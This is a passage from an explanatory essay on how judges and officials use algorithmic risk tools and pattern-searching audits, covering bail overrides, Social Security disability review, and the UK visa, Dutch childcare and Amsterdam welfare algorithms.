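One shortcut is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. This assumption is wrong if judges detain people for good reasons that the score does not include, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Detained people are then riskier than released people with the same score, and the shortcut overstates how well the algorithm performs.

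Angelova and colleagues instead relied on the city assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see trouble from 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see trouble from 16%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone with a low score gives a rate of about 18%, the figure needed to assess the algorithm. The method relies on extending the trend beyond the most lenient judges, but several ways of doing so gave similar results.

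### Bail judges who override the algorithm

The judges in this city saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. They also saw a recommendation and a report with facts that the algorithm did not use. They often overrode the recommendation. A judge may do this because she is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, which does not make her a worse judge of risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants:

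$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, among the defendants whom judge $j$ released. $M_{s(j)}$ is what that rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest scores. If $M_j$ is higher than $M_{s(j)}$, the judge's discretion made her decisions less accurate.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher, an increase of 15%. Discretion made decisions less accurate for 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10%, about six of the 62 judges studied, were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

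The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they cannot justify their overrides on grounds of mercy or just punishment. The results were also similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. The algorithm alone would have made better decisions than most of these judges by the law's standard. The city used this version of the tool from 2016 until early 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews.

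### How recommendations influence judges

A judge learns about risk from a score, and a recommendation also lets her know what others will consider a reasonable decision. Kentucky accidentally made it possible to separate these effects. According to the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous's account of *Algorithmic Help* (2023), Kentucky judges already saw risk scores when the state added recommendations in June 2011 for cases that scored below a fixed cut-off. Cases just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same scores, but only those below it came with a recommendation.

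The economist Alex Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases. If judges had been lenient in half of such cases before, they would then have been lenient in 65% to 70%. Albright suggests that mistakes had less serious consequences for judges because the recommendation reduced their liability if a released defendant caused harm. This kind of incentive, which the formal models of teamwork mostly leave out, may also help explain why the default in Allegheny had such a large effect.

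According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of Albright's 2019 working paper, the racial gap in incarceration grew after Kentucky introduced the tool's recommendations. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode the tool more often for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants when the defendant was Black. Overrides therefore widened the disparity in Kentucky, whereas screeners in Allegheny kept it below what the score alone would have produced.

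Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In a 2024 study, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges departed from the tool's advice. Only race was associated with harsher treatment, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences. The tool's influence declined over time.

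Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Virginia's legislature wanted roughly this trade-off. However, the estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which is a risky assumption because of selective labels. Sentencing judges may also consider punishment and deterrence, so departing from a risk score is not necessarily an error, whereas in the bail study it would be.

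### A randomised trial with a bail judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reports the first field experiment of this kind in a court. In randomly selected cases, a judge received a recommendation and scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool. The judge decided the other cases without them.

Randomisation offers another way around selective labels. Suppose defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and 100 released defendants in the first group commit new offences, compared with 90 in the second. About the same number in each group would have offended if the judge had released everyone. The judge must therefore have stopped about 10 more potential offenders in the second group, though nobody can identify them.

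In a trial of 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that an algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The judge followed them about 70% of the time, and neither kind of error changed significantly. Replacing the judge with either the algorithm's score or the large language model they tested would have made the decisions less accurate.

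The bail study, in which the algorithm beat most judges, may have reached a different result partly because it measured something different. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, and these called for cash bail more often than necessary. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in strictness by setting the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's. The tools also differed, and the trial involved only one judge. Judges vary so much that another might have gained or lost accuracy with the same recommendations.

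### Prediction, comparison and use

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often merge: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool that predicts well may not predict better than a judge, and even one that does may not improve judges' decisions.

They conclude that existing tools can predict offending, but only to a limited extent. One review of six pretrial tools found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Most of the tools use older statistical methods and a few facts, such as age and criminal record. Studies usually measure offending by arrests or convictions, which miss many crimes and depend on where the police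 look.

Comparisons with judges give mixed results. The result most favorable to algorithms comes from a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used a more advanced algorithm. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges in that study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge.

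Little of this potential has appeared in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on these tools, and think this should ease fears of automation bias. Frequent overrides show that judges don't follow recommendations blindly, but a judge who overrides 30% of them may still follow the wrong ones. The Allegheny fault was a more direct test. Screeners handled scores that were too low well, but handled mistaken high-risk notices less well.

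### What the successful overriders had

The successful bail judges would have been hard to identify from their files, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also had similar experience and political affiliations. The one notable difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

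The successful and less successful judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Every judge received a report that could include an out-of-state address or a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant seemed dangerous. The less successful judges gave too much weight to the address, which was a weak sign of risk, and too little to the warning. In a survey, these judges rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the successful judges did. The successful judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. They also required money bail less often than the other judges, and required treatment or counselling more often.

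The less successful judges reacted more strongly to recent events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores, with no detectable gain in accuracy. An override can feel well founded to a judge even when it is a reaction to a recent case involving someone else.

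Besides the score, the Allegheny screeners also had the call and the original records, and the Colorado teams had the current allegation and could consult one another. In Colorado, the tool appeared to reduce some disparities more when larger teams used it, but the county did not assign team sizes at random. The bail study shows that extra information is not enough, because the worst judges had the same reports as the best. A reviewer also has to know which facts matter, which is hard to learn without finding out how past cases ended. Allegheny's screeners rarely found out, and a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

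Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. Nobody has yet tested whether judges who override the algorithm poorly would learn to do it well from this training. A court could instead let only its best judges override, but it would first have to identify them. The study needed years of pooled decisions and near-random assignment of cases to do this. An office that gives its most experienced reviewers the hardest cases could easily mistake them for its worst reviewers.

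## Programs that search past decisions for patterns

The US Social Security Administration decides so many disability claims that it can compare its judges with one another. About 1,500 administrative law judges hear appeals from people denied benefits by state agencies. A successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health coverage (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, 2022). Claimants who lose can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court.

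*An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray and Sklar, 2019) reports that some judges awarded benefits to nearly everyone, while close to a dozen awarded them to fewer than 10% of claimants. The agency was supposed to assign cases at random, so differences this large probably came from the judges. Appeals could correct only the strict judges' mistakes, because a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal. Until 2010, hardly anyone reviewed the most generous judges' awards.

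American courts had tried to make agencies more accurate by giving individuals court-like rights. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that systems deciding huge numbers of cases have struggled despite those rights. The Appeals Council added audits that search finished decisions for recurring errors.

### Counting errors across judges

Before 2008, the Council's staff described the faults in each decision in free-form notes. The Council remanded many faulty decisions, meaning it sent them back to the judges. But *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that the most common reasons for remands hardly changed over the years. Council members had a sense of which errors recurred, but no figures to prove it.

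They therefore turned the agency's rules into a decision tree. Under these rules, a judge answers a fixed sequence of questions, such as whether the claimant has a severe impairment and whether she could still do her old job. The tree maps the correct route to each of about 2,000 possible outcomes. From March 2008, staff examining an appeal answered questions based on this tree, and the software stored their answers. The Council could then count how often judges skipped a step.

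Analysts displayed such counts as heat maps, tables in which darker cells mark more frequent errors. If each row is a type of error and each column is a hearing office, one dark cell suggests that a single office has misunderstood a rule and needs training. If the row is entirely dark, the rule is probably unclear. The Council wrote online training materials for common errors and proposed clearer wording for rules that confused nearly everyone. Glaze and colleagues report that almost all the errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result.

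The data also revealed judges with unusual patterns, usually at least two standard deviations from the average on some measure. Analysts read a sample of 60 or more decisions, studied some of them closely, and reported to managers, who arranged feedback for the judge. These focused reviews did not change the decisions, even when the analysts found them faulty. The agency's regulations also forbid the Council from using a judge's name to choose which cases to correct.

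Starting in late 2010, a new division reviewed a random sample of roughly 3,500 to 7,100 unappealed decisions a year, most of them awards. From these reviews, the Council learned about errors that it could not have found through its ordinary work.

One statistical model identified benefits claims that judges had dismissed on procedural grounds but would probably have granted otherwise. Ray and Sklar say that most of these claimants, much like the applicant who was in hospital, were too impaired to meet the procedural demands of a hearing. A judge who saw one missed appointment might reasonably have dismissed the claim, but the pooled cases showed that the procedure was excluding people the programme was meant to help.

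Another pattern involved fraud by a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, who took more than $600,000 in cash from a lawyer and approved over 3,000 claims from the lawyer's clients. The agency had praised the Huntington office for its output. The agency's analysts identified an irregular pattern there, but their finding did not start the criminal investigation. Most of the judges with unusual patterns showed no sign of fraud.

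### Checking drafts for faults

An audit finds errors after judges have made them. Kurt Glaze, a lawyer at the agency, devised a program called Insight that applies what the Council learned to decisions still in draft. Appeals-level staff have had it since late 2017 and hearing-level staff since late 2018.

Insight extracts the findings from the text of a decision, combines them with the agency's records and checks for about 30 possible faults. For example, if a draft cites a rule for older claimants, the program can check that rule against the claimant's date of birth. Insight does not recommend an outcome or a correction. A person has to decide whether each flag points to a real fault and what to do about it.

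According to Ray and Sklar (2019), Insight correctly identified more than a third of the issues that led the Council to remand a case. It did not examine the medical evidence, so it could fail to flag a decision that followed every step but misread a psychiatrist's report. An office that treated the absence of flags as proof of a sound decision would create a new opportunity for automation bias.

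### What improved, and why the cause is uncertain

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Remands as a share of cases the Appeals Council closed | 21.8% (2010) | 14.3% (2014) |
| Court remands as a share of new court cases | 49.5% (2010) | 37.2% (2013), then 47.4% (2014) |
| Reviewed decisions that the Council did not remand or reverse for reasons within the judge's control | About 70% (2010) | Nearly 90% (2015) |

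The Council's own figures improved greatly, but the Council decides what counts as an error. Less thorough reviews would also have produced fewer remands, and this possibility is hard to dismiss because the Council's output per employee rose from about 100 appeals in 2011 to 146 in 2013. The courts are a more independent check, and their remand rate was almost back to its old level in 2014. That rate is a rough measure because it divides one year's remands by the same year's new cases, while many of the remands concern older cases.

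The agency's inspector general provided another outside check by examining judges who decided many cases and awarded benefits unusually often. The inspector general found quality problems in 66% of cases from 2010 and 28% from 2013. The drop suggests that decisions improved, but the agency had also introduced training, limited some judges' caseloads and begun reviewing unappealed awards. There was no control group of similar offices without these changes, so nobody can tell how much the search for patterns contributed.

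The Council also tested whether its staff worked better when they handled similar cases in succession. A program grouped similar pending appeals, and the usual staff handled them in batches. Ray and Sklar report that this cut processing time by nearly 12% and improved quality by 7.5%, but they do not describe a randomised comparison.

The agency's internal studies associate Insight with better and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands have been limited. In the first release, staff chose whether to use it, and those who volunteered may already have been more careful than their colleagues. Gerald Ray, a senior official who led much of the work, co-wrote all three accounts, which are valuable descriptions of the system but weaker evidence of its effectiveness.

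### Finding decisions that other judges would not have made

The Appeals Council compared decisions with written rules. Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, proposes comparing decisions in the US federal appeals courts with what other judges on the same court would probably have done. Panels of three judges usually decide cases in these courts. He reports that at least 40% of civil cases in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, could have ended differently before another panel.

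A program learns from past appeals to estimate the probability $p$ that a panel would reverse a given lower-court decision. Once a panel has ruled, the panel's "degree of error" is $1-p$ if it reversed and $p$ if it did not. If only 10% of possible panels would have reversed a decision, a panel that reverses it has a 90% degree of error. The court would send such outliers to its other judges, who could comment or rehear the case. A probability near 50% would instead suggest that the law is unclear and that the panel should publish an opinion to clarify it.

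Copus built a model from 16,357 civil appeals decided between 1996 and 2010 and tested it on 1,890 from the next two years. Its AUC was about 0.70, similar to that of the better pretrial risk tools. A judge on the panel dissented in 29% of published decisions with a degree of error above 70%, compared with about 17% of all published decisions, a rate calculated from Copus's counts. Later courts were also more likely to criticise decisions that the model rated as errors.

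The model therefore finds decisions that judges disagree about, although a dissent does not prove that the majority was wrong. The test also covers only published opinions, and the appeals courts leave almost 90% of their decisions unpublished. Unpublished decisions typically receive less attention, so a second look might help most there.

Copus would use the predictions only to direct judges' attention, never to recommend a result. This makes errors in the model less dangerous, since a wrong flag means some extra reading for a judge. But a case without a flag might get less attention than before. In *Attention Supplicants*, a review of the article, Michalski (2020) asks whether a case must receive full attention to be decided justly. Copus wants every case to receive a basic level of attention, which would limit this risk, but anyone who believes in individual justice might want more.

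### Testing whether groups receive different treatment

A court can be consistent and still discriminate if all its judges treat one group worse. Detecting this requires comparing groups. In the benefits office example, the office refuses 20% of applicants in group A and 26% in group B. The next step is to compare applicants whose files are alike in the facts that should matter. The results might be as follows.

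| | Group A refused | Group B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Complete file | 720 of 4,500 (16%) | 600 of 3,750 (16%) |
| Missing payslip | 280 of 500 (56%) | 700 of 1,250 (56%) |
| All applicants | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 1,300 of 5,000 (26%) |

Reviewers in this office treat similar files alike, and the whole gap arises because more people in group B lack a payslip. The office may still be at fault, because if a late payslip is a poor guide to whether someone qualifies, the payslip rule puts group B at a disadvantage for no good reason. A test that only compares people with the same payslip status does not detect that disadvantage. The office should calculate the gap both with and without adjusting for payslip status, and then find out whether the rule is justified.

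The more facts a program compares, the fewer past decisions match on all of them. Copus notes that ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 kinds of case, so a database of 10,000 decisions would hold only about ten of each on average. Programs therefore use regression or machine learning, which draw on roughly similar cases to estimate what would have happened in comparable ones.

The harder problem is a relevant fact that the database lacks. Suppose reviewers find second incomes by reading bank statements, but the form has no field for them. If a second income raises the chance of refusal by the same amount $\gamma$ in both groups, then

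$$\text{measured gap} = \beta + \gamma\,(q_B - q_A)$$

where $\beta$ is the true difference in treatment between otherwise identical applicants, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of each group with a second income. In the table, $\gamma$ is 50 percentage points, and each cell gives group A first and group B second.

| | Have a second income | Refused without one | Refused with one | Refused overall |
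|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 20%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 60%, 60% | 20%, 30% |
| Unequal treatment | 40%, 20% | 10%, 20% | 60%, 70% | 30%, 30% |

In the first row, the missing fact creates a 10-point gap even though reviewers treat everyone alike. In the second, reviewers are 10 points harsher on group B, but the overall rates are identical. An office that checked only the overall rates would investigate the fair reviewers and overlook the unfair ones.

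The office can reduce this uncertainty by having people read a random sample of files from each group and record what the form omits. It can also assign applications to reviewers at random, so that each sees about the same mix of second incomes in each group. If one reviewer's gap is 2 points and another's is 12 over thousands of cases, unrecorded facts cannot explain the difference. The comparison does not show which reviewer is right, and it would not reveal a prejudice that all the reviewers share.

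### Algorithms as detectors of discrimination

In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination can be easier to detect when an algorithm takes part in a decision. An investigator can rerun the algorithm with one fact changed, and can also examine what it was built to predict and which data it learned from. This requires access to the algorithm and its data, so the argument depends on laws that make organisations keep both and disclose them to investigators.

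The argument is strongest for decisions that an algorithm actually makes. A model trained to imitate human reviewers may not copy them accurately, because its data include only the recorded facts. In the example above, the model could rate group B as riskier because it had no information about second incomes. If an office then tested the model by changing the applicant's group, the result would suggest prejudice in reviewers who had none.

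### Objections and possible answers

To compare groups, an office needs to know who belongs to which, but it may not hold data on ethnicity or be free to use it. It could ask applicants to volunteer the information, or estimate it from names and addresses. Mistakes in such estimates usually make a gap look smaller. If the office puts a random 20% of each group in the other group, its six-point gap appears as 3.6 points. The Social Security figures compare judges and types of error, not groups of claimants, so they can't show whether this kind of gap exists.

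Past decisions can also be a poor standard. Many appeals courts leave appeals by people without lawyers largely to staff attorneys, and judges may approve the staff's recommendations with little thought. A program that learned from those results would predict few reversals and send similar appeals to staff attorneys again. Copus acknowledges this danger and suggests comparing these appeals only with one another, giving extra attention to a random selection of cases, and adding the judgments of outside lawyers who have studied the briefs carefully. Only the last two would produce new evidence about what the court had missed.

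Even the existing data can reveal some neglect. Copus's model estimated that about a tenth of civil appeals by people without lawyers had a chance of reversal within the range for other civil cases. Checking decisions against written rules, as the Appeals Council does, depends less on past results, but it cannot reveal that a rule is unfair.

Judges may object that monitoring threatens their independence. Glaze and colleagues note that France has made some analysis of judges a crime. At the Social Security Administration, some managers wrongly believed that the law barred them from examining judges' awards more closely, and many judges distrusted the new quality measures. The agency showed judges their own figures beside their colleagues' averages. A federal advisory body recommended that the agency apply neutral criteria when choosing cases for review and not use that selection to evaluate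 or discipline judges.

Copus would put more public pressure on judges by publishing a list of how many outlier decisions each had issued without a published opinion. That might discourage carelessness, but it could also push judges towards the average when the average is wrong. On such a list, a judge who grants more claims because she finds evidence that others miss would look much like a careless one. Reading a sample of a judge's decisions, as in the focused reviews, is a better way to tell the two apart than publishing a number.

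Finally, reviewers cannot tell from a pattern alone which decisions were wrong. If the benefits office concludes that its payslip rule is unfair, the 980 people it refused without a payslip will still include some who did not qualify. The office could write to all of them, accept other proof of income and have reviewers decide each case again. Only training staff, as in the focused reviews, protects future applicants but leaves people who were wrongly refused without their benefits.

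### Language models that read the files

A language model could turn bank statements and hospital letters into data, so far fewer relevant facts would be missing from an audit, but its mistakes could also create false gaps between groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in each group have a second income, and reviewers refuse 60% of them and 10% of the rest. The model misses 10% of the second incomes in group A but 30% in group B, where more statements are in a foreign language. Among applicants it records as having no second income, the refusal rate is then about 12% in group A and 16% in group B, although reviewers treated both groups alike. People would have to check a random sample of the model's output for each group before relying on the comparison.

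Ray and Sklar warned about a program the agency was developing for disability claims, which would highlight passages in medical records that match the agency's definitions of disabling conditions. A judge has to weigh conflicting evidence, but one who is short of time might read only the highlighted passages. A program that also marked evidence against a finding of disability would reduce this risk, but a hurried judge could still overlook unmarked evidence.

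American agencies are adopting such tools quickly. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) criticise hasty attempts to fix government with AI while cutting the civil service. In April 2025, a task force of the National Academy of Social Insurance, a research organisation, published a report on the Social Security Administration's growing use of AI. The report's principles include preserving human decision-making, according to the Digital Government Hub (2025).

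Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor, working with researchers, have built a test environment for generative AI in unemployment insurance. It includes data on how staff edit their work and how decisions vary between adjudicators. Before a new tool affects any claimant, an agency can use such data to check whether the tool merely reproduces one adjudicator's habits.

In their forthcoming article *The New Due Process* (2027), Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer argue that due process must also cover how courts ensure fair and accurate decisions across large numbers of cases. If judges accepted this, a claimant might be able to challenge a court's failure to look for errors across its cases, as well as how it handled her own.

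## Investigations of arrangements that failed

Few organisations search their own decisions as thoroughly as the Social Security Administration did. More often, someone complains, and inspectors, journalists or courts then work out what happened. Their reports can establish that an arrangement failed and which step went wrong, but not how common such failures are, because people rarely investigate a system that has drawn no complaints.

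In the three European cases that follow, an algorithm selected people for closer checks, but an official formally made each decision.

### The UK visa streaming tool

The Home Office maintained that its visa streaming tool only allocated applications to staff. David Bolt, then the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, looked at how staff used it. His report, *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (2020), describes a database that added up scores for an applicant's nationality, age, occupation, travel history and other facts, including immigration violations by similar applicants over the previous year. The total determined whether the application was rated red (high risk), amber (medium risk) or green (low risk). According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), applicants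 from a list of "suspect" nationalities automatically received a red rating.

The rating determined how much time an officer could spend on an application. In Croydon, the main centre for visit visas, managers expected a fully trained officer to decide 54 green applications a day, but only 22.5 red ones. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that allows about 8 minutes for a green application and 20 for a red one. Officers could have used the extra time to help honest applicants by asking for missing evidence, but staff at all four centres Bolt's team visited felt that managers were reluctant to let them postpone a decision for further checks.

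The rating also affected what an officer could decide alone. An officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application but not to refuse one. The reverse applied to green applications, unless the officer had made further checks or received adverse information. Following the rating therefore took less effort than departing from it, much as the default in Allegheny County made it easier to investigate families with the highest scores. The Home Office warned in its guidance that setting expected grant rates for each colour could cause unconscious bias, but wrote in its instructions on managers' reviews that green cases "should normally fall to be issued".

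In August 2019, officers were granting 99.5% of green applications for African visit visas and 55% of red ones. Foxglove, the campaigning group that helped bring the legal challenge, argued that such differences were evidence of confirmation bias, in which a red rating led officers to give more weight to evidence against the applicant. The rates alone do not prove this, because a tool that predicted risk accurately would also produce a large difference. A better test would compare applications just above and just below the boundary between two colours, as Albright did with bail recommendations in Kentucky.

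Bolt was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, and he watched one officer grant two of them after examining the evidence. He was less sure that officers considered every green application on its merits, because they had to work quickly and rarely refused one. Some staff told his team that relying on the tool was weakening officers' ability to assess risk themselves.

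A red rating could harm even applicants who eventually got their visas. An internal review of Indian applications in September 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of those rated red, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account from the claimants' barristers, describes longer waits and more sceptical officials for applicants from suspect countries.

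The tool's most serious fault was that visa refusals fed back into its ratings. A nationality could get onto the suspect list because of a high number of "adverse events", which included refusals as well as overstaying and illegal work. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applicants from each of two countries do not qualify. The first country is on the list, and officers who spend 20 minutes on each file catch 80 of the 100. Applicants from the second country get green ratings, and officers who spend 8 minutes on each file catch 20. The next year's data will show four times as many refusals for the first country, although its applicants were no riskier. This would happen even if every refusal were correct. If a red rating also made officers refuse people who qualified, the difference would be larger.

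Visitors had little chance to correct the data. People refused a visit visa could not ask for an administrative review, which the Home Office offered to some other applicants who thought an officer had made a mistake. Officials overturned the decision in 27% of the reviews they handled in 2017–18. People with strong cases were probably more likely to ask for a review, so this is not the error rate for all refusals. But it shows that a refusal was not reliable evidence that an applicant had posed a risk.

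No court decided whether the tool was unlawful. The Home Office denied that it discriminated, and British law allowed ministers to authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities. The claimants argued that the ratings went beyond this because they influenced the decisions themselves. When the Home Office dropped the tool, it promised to stop using nationality while it redesigned the process. It replaced the tool with an "interim workflow routing solution", which ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* found was still in use more than two years later.

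### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families went into debt, and Palmiotto adds that the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

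The algorithm gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But the algorithm was responsible for only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated parents in other ways, for example by targeting all customers of a childcare agency they suspected, so the 35,000 accusations do not measure the algorithm's errors.

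The handover from the algorithm to the reviewer failed for lack of information. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the reviewer did not learn why an application had received a high score. If he had known that the applicant's foreign nationality had raised it, he could have discounted the score. Without that knowledge, he had reason to think the system had found something suspicious and to keep looking for it.

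The reviewers also worked under harsh rules. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay the benefits for the whole year, even if the missing amount was small. A reviewer who knew exactly why the algorithm had flagged a family would still have needed the authority to make the repayment proportionate to the mistake. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

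### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam officials developed Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications, with earlier scandals in mind. Normally, a caseworker screens each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted the algorithm to do this screening, flag fewer people and find a larger share of applications with serious errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

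*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes how three employees handled each application the algorithm flagged. One checked whether it needed an investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the final decision. The city also trained staff to use the results and wrote instructions to prevent automation bias.

The algorithm used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the original version using figures the city calculated from confidential records.

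| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the algorithm flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share it wrongly flagged among people who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city decided to equalise the third measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That measure is the product of the first two:

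$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are wrong}$$

If an algorithm flags one group more often than another, it can wrongly flag the same share of people in each group only if a smaller proportion of the first group's flags are wrong. With the flagging rates in the table, lowering the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged from 17.7% to 13.7% would mean that 26% of flags for non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. No technical fix could have let the city avoid choosing which inequality mattered more. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's correction did widen the gap in the proportion of flags that were wrong.

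The city made the correction by reweighting the training data. Applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less if investigators had considered their applications worth investigating, and for more if they had not. The weights for applicants with Western nationalities changed in the opposite direction. The city did not try to correct other differences, such as the one between men and women.

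It tested both versions on recent applications, which experts investigated again without consequences for the applicants. It also measured the caseworkers' own bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. Then it used the reweighted version on nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot.

| Who screened the applications | Bias by nationality | Bias by gender |
|---|---|---|
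| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| Original algorithm, in tests | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often, and non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western ones | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted algorithm, in tests | Little difference | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
| Reweighted algorithm, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

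The pilot also failed on accuracy. In internal tests, the algorithm had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it flagged more applications than they did and was no better at finding those that needed investigating. Published accounts differ on how direct this comparison was. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the algorithm, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the algorithm completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the algorithm's biases with theirs during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is correct, the accuracy comparison relied on the caseworkers' earlier results, and the applications might have changed since then.

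Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra flags to the training data. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold that suited the training cases was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications is a small number for such comparisons. If half of the applicants were women, and the algorithm wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, then women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The new applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier tests.

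Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the algorithm did not discriminate. He and some colleagues wanted about another year to test and improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

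Amsterdam's pilot failed at selection. Reviewers could clear someone the algorithm had wrongly flagged, but only after she had come under suspicion, and they could not control whom it flagged next. Feedback, the step that failed in the visa system, worked much better. Analysts compared groups across all the decisions, found a pattern that no single file would have revealed, and reported it to an official with the power to stop the pilot. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its own welfare algorithm flagged vulnerable groups too often.

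Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's algorithm wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that the correction for nationality had made this difference larger. The city had never tested for this difference, and even its analysts had missed it. All these figures depend on investigators' judgments about which applications needed investigating. The city admitted that these judgments were open to interpretation, so some of the measured bias may have come from the investigators.

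Discrimination in Amsterdam's welfare system continued after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, called the return to the old process "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

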